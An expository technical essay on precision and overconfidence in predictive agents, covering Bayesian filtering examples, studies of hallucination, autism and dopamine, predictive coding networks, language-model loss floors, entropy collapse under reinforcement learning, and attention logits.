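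Control makes an agent's long-range forecasts more precise, but not its estimate of the current temperature. An agent that knows what its heater does can subtract the effect, so heating moves its estimate but leaves the variance of its belief unchanged. With v = 0.01 and s = 1, an agent that only watches the room can predict the temperature a thousand steps ahead with a precision of about 0.1, because the drift accumulates. If it instead uses a heater and a cooler to cancel its estimated deviation from 20 °C at every step, it can predict the temperature at any later step with a precision of 9.5. This is no higher than its precision for the next step, because it can't correct a deviation that it hasn't detected. To raise precision further, it has to reduce the disturbances themselves. Insulation that cut v to 0.0001 would raise the steady precision of its current estimate from 10.5 to 100.

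Tracking the cause of a change also reduces v, without altering the room. If sunlight through a window produces 99% of the variance in the drift, an agent that can predict the sunlight is left with a v of only 0.0001. The sunlight may depend on clouds, which the agent can also track. Researchers have begun to connect such filters into deep networks in which one node predicts the value of another. Each added cause can raise the ceiling further, as long as the agent can observe it well enough and the remaining drift has more causes to find.

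Precision may level off even when the agent has complete knowledge of the causes. If the agent tracks a state like the simulated world that doubled every error at each step, and knows its rule perfectly, with no random drift, the variance before the next reading is 4P instead of P + v, and P settles at ¾s. With s = 1, precision levels off at 1.33 although v is zero, so the agent is barely better informed than it would be with only its latest reading. This ceiling is proportional to 1/s, so a sensor with a tenth of the scatter raises it a hundredfold.

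## What overprecision costs a learner

Noise and change limit how much precision an agent can justify, but it can always assign more. If its prior beliefs are too precise, it ignores evidence, and if it treats its prediction errors as more precise than they are, it changes its beliefs in response to noise.

### Ignoring evidence and chasing noise

Suppose the thermometer agent takes one reading a minute with a precision of 1, starts with an estimate of 20 °C, and assumes the temperature never changes. Someone then sets the heating to 25 °C permanently. The agent's estimate moves halfway to the new temperature in ten minutes if its prior precision is 10, but takes 10,000 minutes, or almost a week, if its prior precision is 10,000.

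The total squared error grows in the same proportion. Before each reading, the wrong starting estimate still causes an error of 5 × prior precision ÷ (prior precision + readings so far). The squares of these errors add up to about 260 for the first agent and 250,000 for the second.

As an example of the opposite failure, suppose the agent visits many rooms whose temperatures vary around 20 °C with a variance of 1. It takes one reading in each room with a thermometer whose noise has a variance of 4. The correct precision weight is 0.2, which gives an average squared error of 0.8. If the agent instead assumes that the thermometer has a precision of 99, its weight is 0.99 and its average squared error is 3.9. Guessing 20 °C in every room, without a thermometer, would give an average squared error of only 1. In general, using a reading increases the average squared error once its weight exceeds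 twice the correct value. A weight that is too low wastes some of the reading's information but never makes the estimate worse than ignoring the reading.

The same mistake can impair learning. If the agent stores each room's reading as a lasting fact about that room, noise from one visit affects every later prediction. The agent then fits its past data closely but generalises badly.

An agent that overstates all its precisions by the same factor makes the same estimates as a calibrated one. It is wrong only about how accurate those estimates are, and squared error doesn't measure that.

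### The price of a wrong precision

The logarithmic score does. It charges an agent the negative logarithm of the probability density that it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the agent's errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and it states r times their true precision. Its average loss then exceeds that of a calibrated agent by

½ (r − 1 − ln r)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The last column converts the loss into the factor by which the agent's density for the outcome typically falls short of the calibrated agent's:

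| Stated ÷ true precision (r) | Extra loss per prediction (nats) | Typical shortfall in density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 6-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 3.3 | 28-fold |
| 100 | 47 | 3 × 10²⁰-fold |

The penalty for stating ten times too much precision is almost five times the penalty for stating ten times too little, and at a factor of a hundred it is 26 times as large. Precision multiplies the squared error, so the penalty for overprecision grows in proportion to r, the factor by which the stated precision is off, while the penalty for underprecision grows only with the logarithm of r.

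An agent that is unsure of its accuracy should therefore err toward stating a lower precision. If its true precision is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, stating the average, 505, adds an average of 11.4 nats of loss per prediction. The best single figure to state is the inverse of the average variance, 19.8, which adds 0.8 nats.

This asymmetry depends on the scoring rule. Forecasters also use the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome in the units of the predicted quantity. Under that score, the loss of an infinitely precise forecast is only 41% higher than that of a calibrated Gaussian one, while a forecast with a hundredth of the right precision has more than four times the calibrated loss. The logarithmic score is still the natural choice for a predictive agent, because the agent minimises a free energy built from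 the same logarithms. The formula for the extra loss gives the free energy per prediction above its minimum.

The penalty is always lowest at r = 1, where the stated precision equals the true precision. An agent whose errors warrant a precision of a million is penalized for stating a thousand but not for stating a million. The best precision to state therefore rises with the agent's accuracy, and the score sets no barrier to stating more, since any finite excess adds only a finite penalty.

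### Hearing a tone that isn't there

Studies of human perception give some idea of how misplaced precision affects a learner. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) asked 59 people to report whether they heard a tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The experiment had 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the first block, the tone often came with the checkerboard, at a volume each person could just detect, so people learned to expect it. In later blocks, the researchers increasingly made the tone fainter or left it out. They counted each report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

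Fifteen participants had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had such an illness but heard no voices, 15 heard voices daily without any diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither. All four groups had some conditioned hallucinations, meaning that they reported tones that were not played. Voice-hearers did so more often, whether or not they had an illness (F(1,55) = 19.59, p < 0.001), and with more confidence. They differed from the others only when there was no tone, or a tone that people would detect only a quarter of the time. A strong prior should have the most influence in these cases, because the sensory evidence is weakest. During conditioned hallucinations, brain regions that respond to tones were more active than when people correctly reported silence, which suggests that they heard something rather than guessed.

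The researchers then fitted a Hierarchical Gaussian Filter with an added parameter, ν, that sets the weight of the prior relative to the observation. A value of 1 means equal weight, and a higher value favours the prior. Voice-hearers had a higher ν, again regardless of diagnosis (F(1,55) = 13.96, p < 0.001).

Since ν is a relative weight, a high value could mean that the prior is too precise or that the senses are not precise enough. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018) point out that either imbalance makes an agent too confident in its prior beliefs. In their simulations, an agent that took turns listening and speaking could hear a voice in silence if it expected one and gave its hearing a low precision. The experiment by Powers and colleagues therefore shows an imbalance, but it does not show that any precision in the brain is too high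 in absolute terms.

The behavioural result has held up fairly well. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) reports that people at high clinical risk of psychosis also have stronger conditioned hallucinations. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) describes the link as consistent across several samples, but also cites studies in which people prone to hallucinations seemed to generally expect to hear speech in noise and were not especially sensitive to the expectations the experimenters had taught them.

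Strong priors do not characterise schizophrenia as a whole either, because one prior can be too weak in a person while another is too strong. *Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of images that people can see in two ways. Most people tend to see the Necker cube from above, which may reflect a lifelong prior, and this tendency is weaker in people with schizophrenia. But when experimenters led people to expect an ambiguous sphere to turn a particular way, the expectation biased perception more in those with more severe psychotic symptoms.

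### Prediction errors and volatility in autism

In 2014, Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues proposed that autism involves the opposite failure, in which autistic people assign a uniformly high and inflexible precision to prediction errors (summarised in Arthur, Vine and colleagues, 2023, *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder*). Every small deviation would then seem to call for a change in beliefs, much as the agent with the cheap thermometer revised its estimate after every fluctuation.

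In *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment*, Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017) located the problem one level higher, in beliefs about change. In their task, a high or low tone predicted whether a picture would show a house or a face, and the researchers changed the rule from time to time. Judging by response times and pupil size, autistic adults were less surprised than other adults by unexpected pictures, and those who were less surprised had more severe symptoms. According to the fitted model, the autistic adults learned too much about volatility when the rules changed, and an agent that expects the rules to change at any moment has little reason to be surprised when a picture violates the current one.

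Plank, Pior and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting emotional valence in autism*, extended the task to emotional faces, using the same trial structure and computational model. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Over 336 trials, a tone predicted whether a face would look happy or fearful. They found no robust differences between 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults in estimated volatility or in how learning rates changed, and response times and pupil sizes were largely comparable. The study used different pictures, so it isn't an exact replication, and the researchers suspect that their stable blocks were too short for people to learn the rules fully. The results still count against the idea that a general tendency to overestimate volatility explains difficulties with reading emotions in autism.

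Other results are mixed too. Plank and colleagues list studies of learned associations, card sorting and grip force that found no group difference in estimated volatility. Arthur and colleagues modelled two everyday movements. In the first, autistic and non-autistic participants lifted objects whose size was a poor guide to their weight, and their grip force showed what weight they expected. Data from 55 people gave no evidence of persistently weak priors or persistently overweighted sensory information. With that sample, the study had an 85% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 50% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), so it can't rule out medium effects.

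In the second task, which measured where people looked before intercepting a ball, autistic participants had more trouble adjusting their learning rates when the environment changed. They did not seem to treat it as constantly volatile. Arthur and colleagues conclude that difficulty adjusting precision to the context explains autistic perception better than precision that is always too high. If they are right, the problem is inflexibility, and an agent with moderate but fixed precisions could have the same problem.

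### Trust, dopamine and delusion

All these studies compare people who already differ, so they can't show that a change in precision causes a change in learning. A drug trial by Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues (2023), *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*, comes closer. They gave men either a placebo or 800 mg of sulpiride, an antipsychotic that blocks one family of dopamine receptors. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who got which. The researchers analysed data from 76 participants, 38 in each group.

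Each man played 25 rounds of a trust game with each of two partners, one programmed to be mostly fair and the other mostly unfair. In every round he could invest up to ten points, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner then either evened out the payoffs or kept everything. Men who had taken sulpiride changed their investment by 0.63 points more from one round to the next (95% credible interval 0.12 to 1.12), a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In the fitted model, their beliefs about the partners were less precise, so each new action by a partner changed those beliefs more.

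The researchers detected no difference in earnings between the men on sulpiride and the others, so the loss of precision did not measurably help or hurt them in this game. Mikus and colleagues attribute the drug's effect mainly to men with a gene variant linked to higher dopamine availability, but the evidence for that is weaker. The drug had a credible effect on how often carriers of the variant raised their investment after fair treatment and cut it after a betrayal. It had no credible effect on the other men, but the difference between the two groups was not itself credible.

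Schizophrenia complicates any simple link between precision and rigidity. *Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people with the diagnosis tended to revise their beliefs more than other people did after unexpected information and less after expected information. Both tendencies suggest an imprecise model of the world. Yet delusions, which people hold with great certainty against the evidence, had no consistent relationship to either tendency.

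Adams and colleagues simulated one way an imprecise model could become rigid. On each of 250 trials, their agent chose between a blue and a green card after hearing from an advisor who might or might not be trustworthy. It also decided whether to trust the advisor, and it treated this decision as making the advisor trustworthy or untrustworthy, so its own distrust became evidence against the advisor. Repetition turned the decision into a habit, which strengthened the belief further. When the agent also gave little weight to what it observed and had high confidence in its policies, it could settle into a false belief about the advisor that contrary evidence no longer changed. Lowering its confidence in its policies, as a stand-in for antipsychotic drugs, allowed it to give up that belief. No change in a single parameter was both necessary and sufficient for delusions, so checking each of an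 agent's precisions separately could miss overprecision that comes from their interaction.

Most of this research can be criticised for modelling after the fact. Researchers record behaviour, fit a flexible model to it and interpret the parameters, and the same theory can often accommodate opposite findings. Powers and colleagues note that earlier studies had found both weak and strong priors in psychosis, and suggest that the two may occur at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. That may be true, but a theory that allows either kind of prior at any level excludes very little. In their own data, participants with psychosis were slower to notice that the link between the checkerboard and the tone was becoming less reliable, which the researchers say could reflect either a strong prior that the link is fixed or a weak prior about volatility. Preregistration and random assignment reduce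 this freedom of interpretation. The preregistered study of emotional faces found no robust effect, and the randomised drug trial found a small one.

### Why an agent may have to discount its senses to move

Active inference adds a reason why some precisions must be low while others are high. In this theory, the brain moves an arm by predicting how the arm would feel in its new position, and reflexes in the spinal cord then move the arm until the actual feeling matches the prediction. At first the prediction is false, because the arm hasn't moved. Limanowski and colleagues argue that if the brain gave full weight to the arm's signals, it would correct the prediction and the person would stay still. The brain therefore has to lower the precision of those signals during the movement, a process they call sensory attenuation.

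Suppose an agent predicts, with a precision of 1, that its arm is 30 cm higher than it is. If sensory precision is 4, perception lowers the estimate to 6 cm above the arm's actual position, which leaves 6 cm of error for the reflexes to remove. A sensory precision of 99 leaves only 0.3 cm, and a sensory precision of 0.25 leaves 24 cm. If the reflexes respond to error with a fixed strength, the arm moves fastest when sensory precision is lowest.

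The conclusion depends on that fixed strength. In the equations of Millidge and colleagues, the push towards an action is the error multiplied by the same sensory precision that corrects the estimate. This makes the pushes for the three cases 24, about 30 and 6, so higher sensory precision makes the arm move faster. The argument for attenuation assumes that the brain can keep the precision for revising beliefs low while separately giving the reflexes enough gain. In the simulated pointing arm of Limanowski and colleagues, raising the sensory precision left movement relatively normal but greatly exaggerated the tendon reflexes, which is closer to what a shared precision would produce.

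Measurements on people do show attenuation. When researchers electrically stimulate a nerve in the arm, the response over the cortex is smaller while the person moves or prepares to move. Limanowski and colleagues report that in patients with Parkinson's disease who are slow to start and sustain movements, this reduction is weak or absent without dopamine medication and returns with it. This fits the theory, but because the medication restores both movement and attenuation, the finding doesn't show which depends on the other.

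Attenuation also discards information. Benrimoh and colleagues' simulated speaker treats sound and silence as equally likely whenever it talks, so that silence doesn't count as evidence that it isn't speaking. As a result, it learns nothing from its hearing while it talks.

The requirement concerns relative precision, one channel at a time, so a designer could still raise all the precisions together. A designer can also avoid the conflict by using conventional optimal control, which Limanowski and colleagues contrast with active inference. The controller then computes motor commands directly instead of predicting sensations that are not yet true, so a robot can move without giving its sensory signals less precision.

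### Growing surer of a falsehood

So far the agent's model has been broadly right, and only its precisions were wrong. If the model itself is wrong, ordinary Bayesian updating can produce overprecision even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a room stays at 20 °C, but the thermometer always reads half a degree too high and the agent's model doesn't include that possibility. After 1,000 readings with a precision of 4 each, the agent believes that the temperature is about 20.5 °C with a precision of 4,000. Its stated standard deviation is 0.016 of a degree, so the true temperature is more than 30 standard deviations away. On the logarithmic score, the belief does about 500 nats worse than a calibrated one would. After 100,000 readings it does about 50,000 nats worse, because the agent's error stays the same as its confidence rises.

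The agent is badly overprecise about the room's temperature, but its prediction errors won't reveal this. It predicts thermometer readings of 20.5 and gets readings that average 20.5 with the scatter it expects, so it is calibrated about the thermometer.

More data can even worsen the predictions. In 2017, the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this with linear regression. Their models assumed that the noise was the same for every data point, but it varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian updating favored worse and worse models with more and more terms. Their remedy was to raise the likelihood to a power, η, which they called the learning rate and which is different from the precision weight. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while setting it to 0.1 makes ten observations count as one.

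*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) gives an example in which adjusting the learning rate η corrects the error exactly. An agent estimates the mean of some data but assumes the wrong noise variance. If it assumes a variance of 0.1 when the true variance is 1, it treats each observation as ten times as informative as it is, and setting η to 0.1 restores the correct posterior.

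Lee and colleagues set some data aside and choose the η that makes the held-out data most probable, because the agent cannot find η by giving it a prior and estimating it from the same data as everything else. How they score the held-out data depends on the agent's goal. If the agent wants to predict single observations, it scores each held-out observation separately. If it wants to hold a belief about a parameter with the right degree of certainty, it scores them all together, because their joint probability is sensitive to how sure the agent is about the parameter they share.

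The choice matters more as the agent gets more data. After 1,000 thermometer readings, uncertainty about the room's temperature adds only 0.00025 to the thermometer's own variance of 0.25 when the agent predicts the next reading. Setting η to 0.1 raises that to 0.0025, which increases the prediction's variance by about 1%, although the stated precision about the room falls tenfold. Lee and colleagues cite a general result by McLatchie and colleagues that predictive performance hardly depends on η when there is enough training data. An agent with a lot of data that checks only its next predictions can therefore be far too sure of its parameters without noticing.

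Held-out data also can't correct the thermometer that reads half a degree too high, because the held-out readings contain the same bias. The method of Lee and colleagues aims to cover the parameter value that fits the data best within the model, which here is 20.5 °C. No fixed η would be enough either, because this bias limits the precision the agent can justify to about 4, so η would have to fall in inverse proportion to the number of readings. A second, independent thermometer would be far more useful.

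A reduced η does help when an agent carries old data into a new setting. Lee and colleagues describe work by Shen and colleagues on using one data set to form a prior for another, as one might use a drug trial in adults to inform a trial in children. If the true parameters of the two differ, the η for the old data goes to zero as both data sets grow, so the agent discards the certainty it gained from the old data.

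### When sharper beliefs predict better

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues compared the predictions of Bayesian neural networks with those of "cold" versions, in which they raised the whole posterior, prior included, to a power greater than 1. This concentrates the posterior on fewer settings of the network's weights, as if the evidence were stronger than it is. The cold versions predicted better on image and text classification, although the reasoning above implies they should have predicted worse. The ordinary Bayesian posterior even did worse than a single conventionally trained network.

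Laurence Aitchison suggested that the way people build data sets could be responsible. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a blurred picture a cat and 30% a dog, and the data set's makers keep a picture only if three annotators agree. All three say "cat" with probability 0.343 and "dog" with probability 0.027, so 93% of the surviving labels for such pictures are "cat". If a network's likelihood models each label as one annotator's choice, it overstates the noise in the labels. Raising that likelihood to the third power corrects this exactly.

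Pavel Izmailov and colleagues later sampled the posterior far more accurately and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. Without it, the advantage of cold posteriors largely disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had suspected that poor priors over the network's weights caused the effect. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that selective labelling, augmentation and poor priors can each produce the effect alone, though they did not find the effect in a real data set curated in the way Aitchison describes.

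On the labelling account, the ordinary posterior was underprecise because its likelihood overstated the noise. If the thermometer agent assumed a noise variance of 1 when the true variance was 0.25, it would have the same problem and would need an η of 4 to be calibrated. Cold posteriors therefore show that an agent's evidence can justify more precision than the posterior it computes from its model has. They don't show that precision beyond the agent's actual accuracy is harmless. A designer who finds that sharpening helps can look for the overstated noise or the poor prior and correct that instead.

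## Precision in larger artificial systems

Researchers have little direct evidence about how precision changes as artificial systems grow, because most deep predictive coding networks fix every precision at one. In a recent network that learns its precisions, the precisions rose by orders of magnitude, but the network was less accurate than one that held them fixed. Large language models store no such precisions, but several of their quantities behave somewhat like precisions. Some of these can grow during training until learning stalls or the run fails, though engineers usually intervene first.

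### A deep network that learns its precisions

When every precision is one, a network's free energy is half the sum of its squared errors. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) still uses this form. In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) blame this simplification for two long-standing problems with predictive coding networks, slow training and a loss of accuracy as the networks get deeper.

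Their alternative is a deep network built from Hierarchical Gaussian Filter nodes, so every unit stores a precision as well as an estimate. To train it on a picture, the program sets the input units to the pixels and the output units to the correct label. Predictions pass from the pixels towards the label, and errors pass back. Each unit then uses a formula to revise its estimate and precision once, whereas ordinary predictive coding networks make many small adjustments, typically 32 to 128 per example. Finally, each connection changes in proportion to the error multiplied by a precision.

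A unit can also have a volatility parent, a second unit that lowers the first unit's precision after surprising errors. Without one, a unit's precision settles at a level that depends on the network's structure and not on how well the unit predicts. Baskakovs and colleagues switched the volatility parents off in their main experiments and set the log-volatility to −10. This choice caps every predicted precision at about 22,000.

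They compared the deep filter with a conventional network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which sends an error signal back from the output through every layer. The third competitor was a predictive coding network with its precisions fixed at one. All three learned to classify small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

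| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Precision fixed at one | Deep filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 128 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

The deep filter avoided the collapse at eight layers, but backpropagation was still slightly better there. We can't credit precision alone for the improvement, since the filter also replaces repeated adjustments with a single update and handles pictures one at a time. The researchers also picked each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the test pictures, so all the results look somewhat better than they should. With two small hidden layers, the filter also had the lowest error both when it learned from a stream of single pictures and when it learned from a small training set.

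Another experiment tested whether accumulated precision would stop the network from relearning. After training the networks on 6,000 pictures, the researchers shuffled the labels of five of the ten classes every 64 iterations, about 47 times. They never reset the filter's precisions. The filter recovered faster after each shuffle than its two competitors and had a lower error between shuffles. But its volatility parents were off, so it could not lower its precisions in response to a shuffle. The result shows that a network can keep learning with precisions that level off at a fixed value, but the experiment didn't test whether learning the precisions from errors helps.

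Baskakovs and colleagues tested that separately on a much smaller problem. The network had to assign points on a four-armed spiral to two classes, using 12 units per layer and either 6 or 16 layers. One version had a volatility parent in every hidden layer, and the other kept its precisions fixed. Over ten runs, both versions solved the task with 6 layers in fewer than 20 passes through the data. Both also learned with 16 layers, but the fixed version did better at both depths.

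In the version that learned its precisions, they rose by several orders of magnitude, and the deepest layer became the most precise. This steadied the precision-weighted errors, as the theory predicts, but not the changes to the connections. The researchers attribute this to the growing gap in precision between layers. They had already replaced the precision factor in the learning rule with a share, which is the predicted unit's precision divided by the sum of its precision and the predicting unit's. If the predicting unit is a thousand times as precise, the share is 1/1,001 and the connection hardly changes. The share depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so the loss at 16 layers is evidence against a large imbalance between layers but little evidence about high precision throughout a network.

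### Depth and the size of a step

Researchers have also made predictive coding networks deeper without learning their precisions. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) measured the squared error in each layer of a ten-layer image classifier. The error was several orders of magnitude larger near the label than near the picture, so the early layers received almost no signal to learn from. If such a network set each layer's precision to the inverse of its average squared error, the early layers would get enormous precisions because their errors were so small. Those precisions would reflect how little signal had reached the early layers rather than how well they predict.

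Qi and colleagues set the precisions by hand instead. In their "spiking" scheme, each layer's precision jumps at the moment the error signal first reaches it and then returns to one. The jump is to 1 divided by the step size, so with a step size of 0.05 the precision is briefly 20. They combined this with "forward updates", which measure the errors for learning against the network's initial predictions. The table shows their accuracies in percent, on CIFAR-10 for the first three depths and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, for the last:

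| Method | 5 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 89.4 | 89.9 | 92.2 | 44.5 |
| Precision fixed at one | 88.0 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 23.0 |
| Spiking precision alone | 88.1 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 18.4 |
| Forward updates alone | 88.8 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 31.6 |
| Both | 89.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 42.5 |

A burst of high precision was useful in combination with a better learning rule. Alone, it helped at ten layers and hurt at fifteen.

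The step size in this scheme also limits how high precision can go. Suppose an agent approaches its best estimate gradually, as these networks do. If the total precision acting on the estimate is Π and the step size is h, then

new distance from the best estimate = (1 − hΠ) × old distance

The distance shrinks only if 1 − hΠ lies between −1 and 1, which requires hΠ to be less than 2. With a step size of 0.1, total precision must stay below 20. At 10, a single step removes the distance. At 15, the estimate overshoots by half the distance but still converges. At 20, it alternates forever between two equally wrong values, and above 20 it moves further away with each step. The thermometer agent's estimate went from 20 °C to 28 and then to −4 because its total precision was 50.

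A smaller step size raises the limit on precision but requires more steps. Suppose one belief in a network has a precision of a million and another has a precision of 1. The first belief requires a step size below 0.000002, and at that size the second needs about 350,000 steps to move halfway to its best value. The difficulty comes from the ratio between the precisions. If both were a million, a step size of 0.000001 would bring each belief to its best value in one step.

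Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, analyse the same limit in whole networks, where the steepest curvature of the free energy takes the place of total precision. They found that the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature grows with a network's width, grows even more with its depth, and rises further during training. The ratio grows even with every precision fixed at one, because the connections between layers also contribute to the curvature. A larger network can therefore reach the step-size limit even if its precisions stay the same.

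Innocenti and colleagues then trained networks with up to 128 layers by scaling down each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth. For 128 layers of 512 units, the factor is roughly 1/250. The deepest networks classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly after five passes through the data, and about 89% of the clothing pictures after fewer than fifteen. The curvature remained just as uneven. These data sets are easy, but the results show that a very deep predictive coding network can work without learned precisions. A follow-up paper, *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026), shows for linear networks that without such scaling the output explodes during training as width increases. With the scaling, the learning signals of networks much wider than they are deep converge to those of backpropagation.

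The deep filter of Baskakovs and colleagues avoids the limit when updating its estimates, because its formula divides by the total precision and so reaches the answer in one step. The limit can return when the connections are learned. If a learning rule multiplies the error by precision, with a learning rate of 0.001 and an input of 1, a connection overshoots further with each update once precision exceeds 2,000. A rule that uses a share of the total precision avoids this, because the share can't exceed 1. These limits all come from a system's design, but number formats impose others. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) clips probabilities at the 32-bit resolution of about 0.00000012 when scoring its learned models, so log odds can't exceed about 16.

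### The floor under a language model's loss

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is the average logarithmic score of those predictions. A lower loss means the model puts more probability on the right tokens, so the loss combines sharpness with accuracy. The loss is closer to the precision that an agent's errors justify than to the precision the agent states.

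In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the losses of language models with power laws that had no constant term, which taken literally would let the loss fall to zero. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They estimated E, the part that neither more parameters nor more data removes, at 1.69 nats per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16. A tenfold increase in parameters would cut the first of these to about 0.04 and leave the second unchanged. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82.

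The two estimates of the constant, losses of 1.69 and 1.82, correspond to typical probabilities of 18% and 16% for the correct token. If the constant is real, it is an evidential ceiling like the one predicted by the argument from irreducible noise, because the preceding text doesn't determine the next token. But researchers infer it by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained, and the two estimates differ by more than unlimited parameters could reduce the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model. The value also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Because the constant is an average, it doesn't limit confidence about any one token, and a model can assign nearly all its probability to the correct last word of a famous quotation.

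### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Training on text rewards a language model for giving each token the right probability. The reinforcement learning that often follows rewards good answers, whatever probability the model gave them. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), this later training worsened calibration. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

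Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a program verified as correct. Before training, the model usually gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised entropy. Lowering entropy made the model more overconfident and raising it made the model less so, which is better evidence that entropy affects overconfidence than a correlation would be.

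They average the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This does not strictly measure calibration, since a correct answer can have a low average simply because it could have been worded in many ways. When the gap shrinks, these probabilities have become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the text it writes. Like policy precision, this entropy reflects how sharply the model chooses, but it can also fall because the model has found a much better option. In many training runs it falls almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the collapse by the relation between a token's probability and its reward. If the rewarded tokens are mostly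 ones that were already probable, each update makes them even more probable.

Across runs in which they did nothing to control entropy, Cui and colleagues could fit the reward R from the entropy H alone:

R = −a × e^H + b

The fit gives a maximum reward of *b* − *a*, at zero entropy. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes *a* as the efficiency with which a model turns entropy into performance. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on eleven models, after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

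The ceiling in this equation depends on the training method, because the same paper describes methods that exceed it. One method penalises large changes to the tokens that contribute most to the collapse in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running the experiments in the verl training software, this method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 45.8% to 52.2%. The largest gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was 2.0 points. The larger model therefore lost more performance without entropy control, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

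Jin and colleagues show that a model can improve without losing entropy. They added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than that of the model whose entropy collapsed. They also found that the relation between entropy and performance during training differed between tests. Accuracy on a coding test was higher when entropy was lower (a rank correlation of −0.89), but accuracy on a test of following instructions was higher when entropy was higher (0.63).

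Whether entropy collapses depends on ordinary training settings. The algorithm Jin and colleagues used limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, unlikely tokens that led to correct answers could gain more probability, and entropy rose during training. Entropy was lower with smaller training sets, so adding data counteracted the collapse in this case.

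In some cases concentration has stopped learning, and in others it has reversed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. *STARE* (2026) reports that such a collapse limits how many training steps are useful, and that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), a collapsed model was trained to reproduce a smoother version of its own probabilities, and it then reached a higher reward than continued training produced. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found that entropy can spike repeatedly in agents that use tools over many steps.

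*Long-MDR* (2026) separates a warranted fall in entropy from a harmful one. A model that has found a better way to solve a problem should choose it more consistently, so the method treats a fall as a collapse only if entropy keeps dropping after the reward has stopped rising. It then restores an earlier copy of the model and continues training with a stronger bonus for entropy. The same test could help judge an agent's policy precision, since we can't tell from a high value alone whether it is warranted.

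### Attention logits and the caps on them

A language model also contains quantities that act as inverse temperatures inside each layer. In the attention step, the model calculates how much each earlier token contributes to its representation of the current one. It multiplies a "query" vector for the current token by a "key" vector for each earlier token to get a score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into weights. Doubling every logit sharpens the weights exactly as doubling policy precision sharpens a choice between policies.

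*Learning Less Is More* (2026) derives how far apart the logits must be for attention to be sharp. To give one of N tokens a weight of at least 1 − ε, they must span at least

ln[ (N − 1)(1 − ε) ÷ ε ]

Putting 99% of the weight on one token requires a logit span of 11.5 when there are 1,000 tokens and 17 when there are 256,000. In practice, logits can grow far larger. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) describes a small language model without the usual normalisation layers whose largest logit rose from 40,000 at step 6,750 to 6.2 billion about thirty steps later. The run failed when the computer could no longer represent the numbers.

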